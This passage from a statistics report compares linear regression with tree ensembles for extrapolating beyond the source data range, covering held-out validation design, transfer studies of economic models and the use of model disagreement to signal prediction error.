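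Three curves from earlier in the report show how well the last of these can work. For each, the analyst fits a line and a tree with very small leaves to the lower half of the source range, tests them on the upper half and picks the one with the lower error. The analyst then refits both to all the source data and predicts a target range of equal width just beyond it. The table gives mean squared errors, with the line's before the slash and the tree's after it.

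| True relationship | Source range | Error on held-out half | Choice | Error on target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x² | 0 to 1 | 0.08 / 0.16 | Line | 1.3 / 2.5 |
| 4x(1 − x) | 0 to 0.5 | 0.08 / 0.03 | Tree | 1.3 / 0.2 |
| min(2x, 20) | 0 to 10 | 0 / 33 | Line | 133 / 0 |

The choice is right for the first two curves but wrong for the third, because that curve levels off exactly where the source data end.

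The size of the held-out part matters too. For x², holding out only the top fifth would narrowly favour the tree, with an error of 0.041 against 0.043 for the line. Over such a short distance, the line's poor fit at the edge outweighs the benefit of following the trend. The held-out part should therefore be about as far from the remaining data, relative to their range, as the target is from the source.

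Results on real data are mixed. Validation on later periods could have picked the wrong model for the icebreaker. Validation on new conditions helped tune a neural network in Wild-Tab, but tuning one is easier than choosing between two kinds of model.

Tuning a model by ordinary validation can make it transfer worse. In the lottery study, *The Transfer Performance of Economic Models* (Andrews, Fudenberg and colleagues, 2023), the flexible methods transferred worse after tuning within one group of people than with default settings. A likely explanation is that tuning adapted the methods to the particular lotteries in that group. Deeper trees cannot explain the forest's result, because the default forest already grew its trees to full depth.

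More elaborate rules for validating on source data may not help. Liu and colleagues compared three ways of choosing model settings for predicting incomes in Puerto Rico from Californian data: the highest average accuracy, the smallest gap between subgroups, and the highest accuracy in the worst subgroup. The results did not differ significantly, but choosing settings by accuracy on Puerto Rican validation data substantially improved the tree ensembles.

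Even a direct comparison on target outcomes needs a fair number of cases. Suppose one classifier is right 3 percentage points more often than another, and exactly one of them is right in 15% of cases. The comparison then needs about 660 target outcomes for the difference to reach two standard errors.

### Learning from earlier shifts

An analyst with data from many groups or places can check how well each model predicted some of them after being fitted to others. Andrews and colleagues did this to forecast errors on a new group. They also relaxed the assumption that the new group comes from the same population as the old ones. The worst-case upper limit on the error was no higher for prospect theory than for the random forest at any percentile from the median upwards, however different they allowed the new population to be.

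The ratio between the two models' errors was predicted from simple summaries of the lotteries, such as the average and range of the prizes. The table gives the mean squared error of these predictions with different sets of information.

| Information used | Linear regression | Random forest |
|---|---|---|
| None (a constant prediction) | 2.57 | 2.57 |
| Target lotteries only | 2.61 | 2.52 |
| Training lotteries only | 1.00 | 0.98 |
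| Both | 0.94 | 0.76 |

The training lotteries alone provided most of the useful information, so poor coverage in the training data was a warning sign even when the target was unknown.

This is the most direct evidence here that input data can predict how two models will compare, but the method first needs outcomes from many earlier transfers. The accuracy may also be overstated, because each group appears in many pairs. If the cross-validation split the pairs at random, the predictor's training data included other transfers involving the same groups. A simple version of the predictor, a tree with one split, would never have changed the choice of model, because it predicted a higher error for the forest than for prospect theory whichever group the models trained on. The prediction mainly showed how much error choosing the forest would add.

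### When a line and a tree ensemble disagree

An analyst can also compare the two models' predictions on the target. King and Zeng define model dependence as the difference between the predictions of two plausible models that fit the data about equally well. They prove that if two models agree at a central point of the data, their predictions at distance D from it can differ by at most about

(L₁ + L₂) × D,

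where L₁ and L₂ are limits on the models' slopes. The proof excludes step functions, and therefore ordinary trees. But a tree is flat beyond its last split, so with one feature, the line moves relative to the tree by exactly its slope for each further unit.

When two models' predictions differ widely, at least one of them must have a large error. For a house of 500 m², the line fitted to the four invented sales predicts 900 thousand and the single tree predicts 310 thousand. Whatever the true price, at least one of them is off by 295 thousand or more, but the disagreement does not show which. Some disagreement is also normal within the training range, because a tree can fit curves that a line cannot, so the analyst should compare the gap for a new house with the usual gap on held-out source data.

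Models that agree can still both be wrong. If every house price falls by a tenth, both models' predictions will be too high but as close to each other as before. Linear regression and boosted one-split trees also gave the same wrong answer for a new combination of features when the true relationship contained an interaction. King and Zeng similarly criticise comparing only a few convenient models, because the comparison may leave out plausible models that would give a different answer.

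Disagreement among the trees of one forest is a weaker signal of error, because every tree's predictions become constant beyond the training data. In Meyer and Pebesma's example with 50 training points, the pattern of disagreement across the map did not match that of the true errors, while the dissimilarity index had a correlation of 0.71 with the true errors.

Disagreement between models can also show where new outcome data from the target population would be most useful. Liu and colleagues trained one model on Californian incomes and another on Puerto Rican incomes, and found that their predictions differed most for groups such as college graduates in business and education jobs. Adding 250 Puerto Rican cases from these groups to the training data improved accuracy there more than adding 250 random ones.
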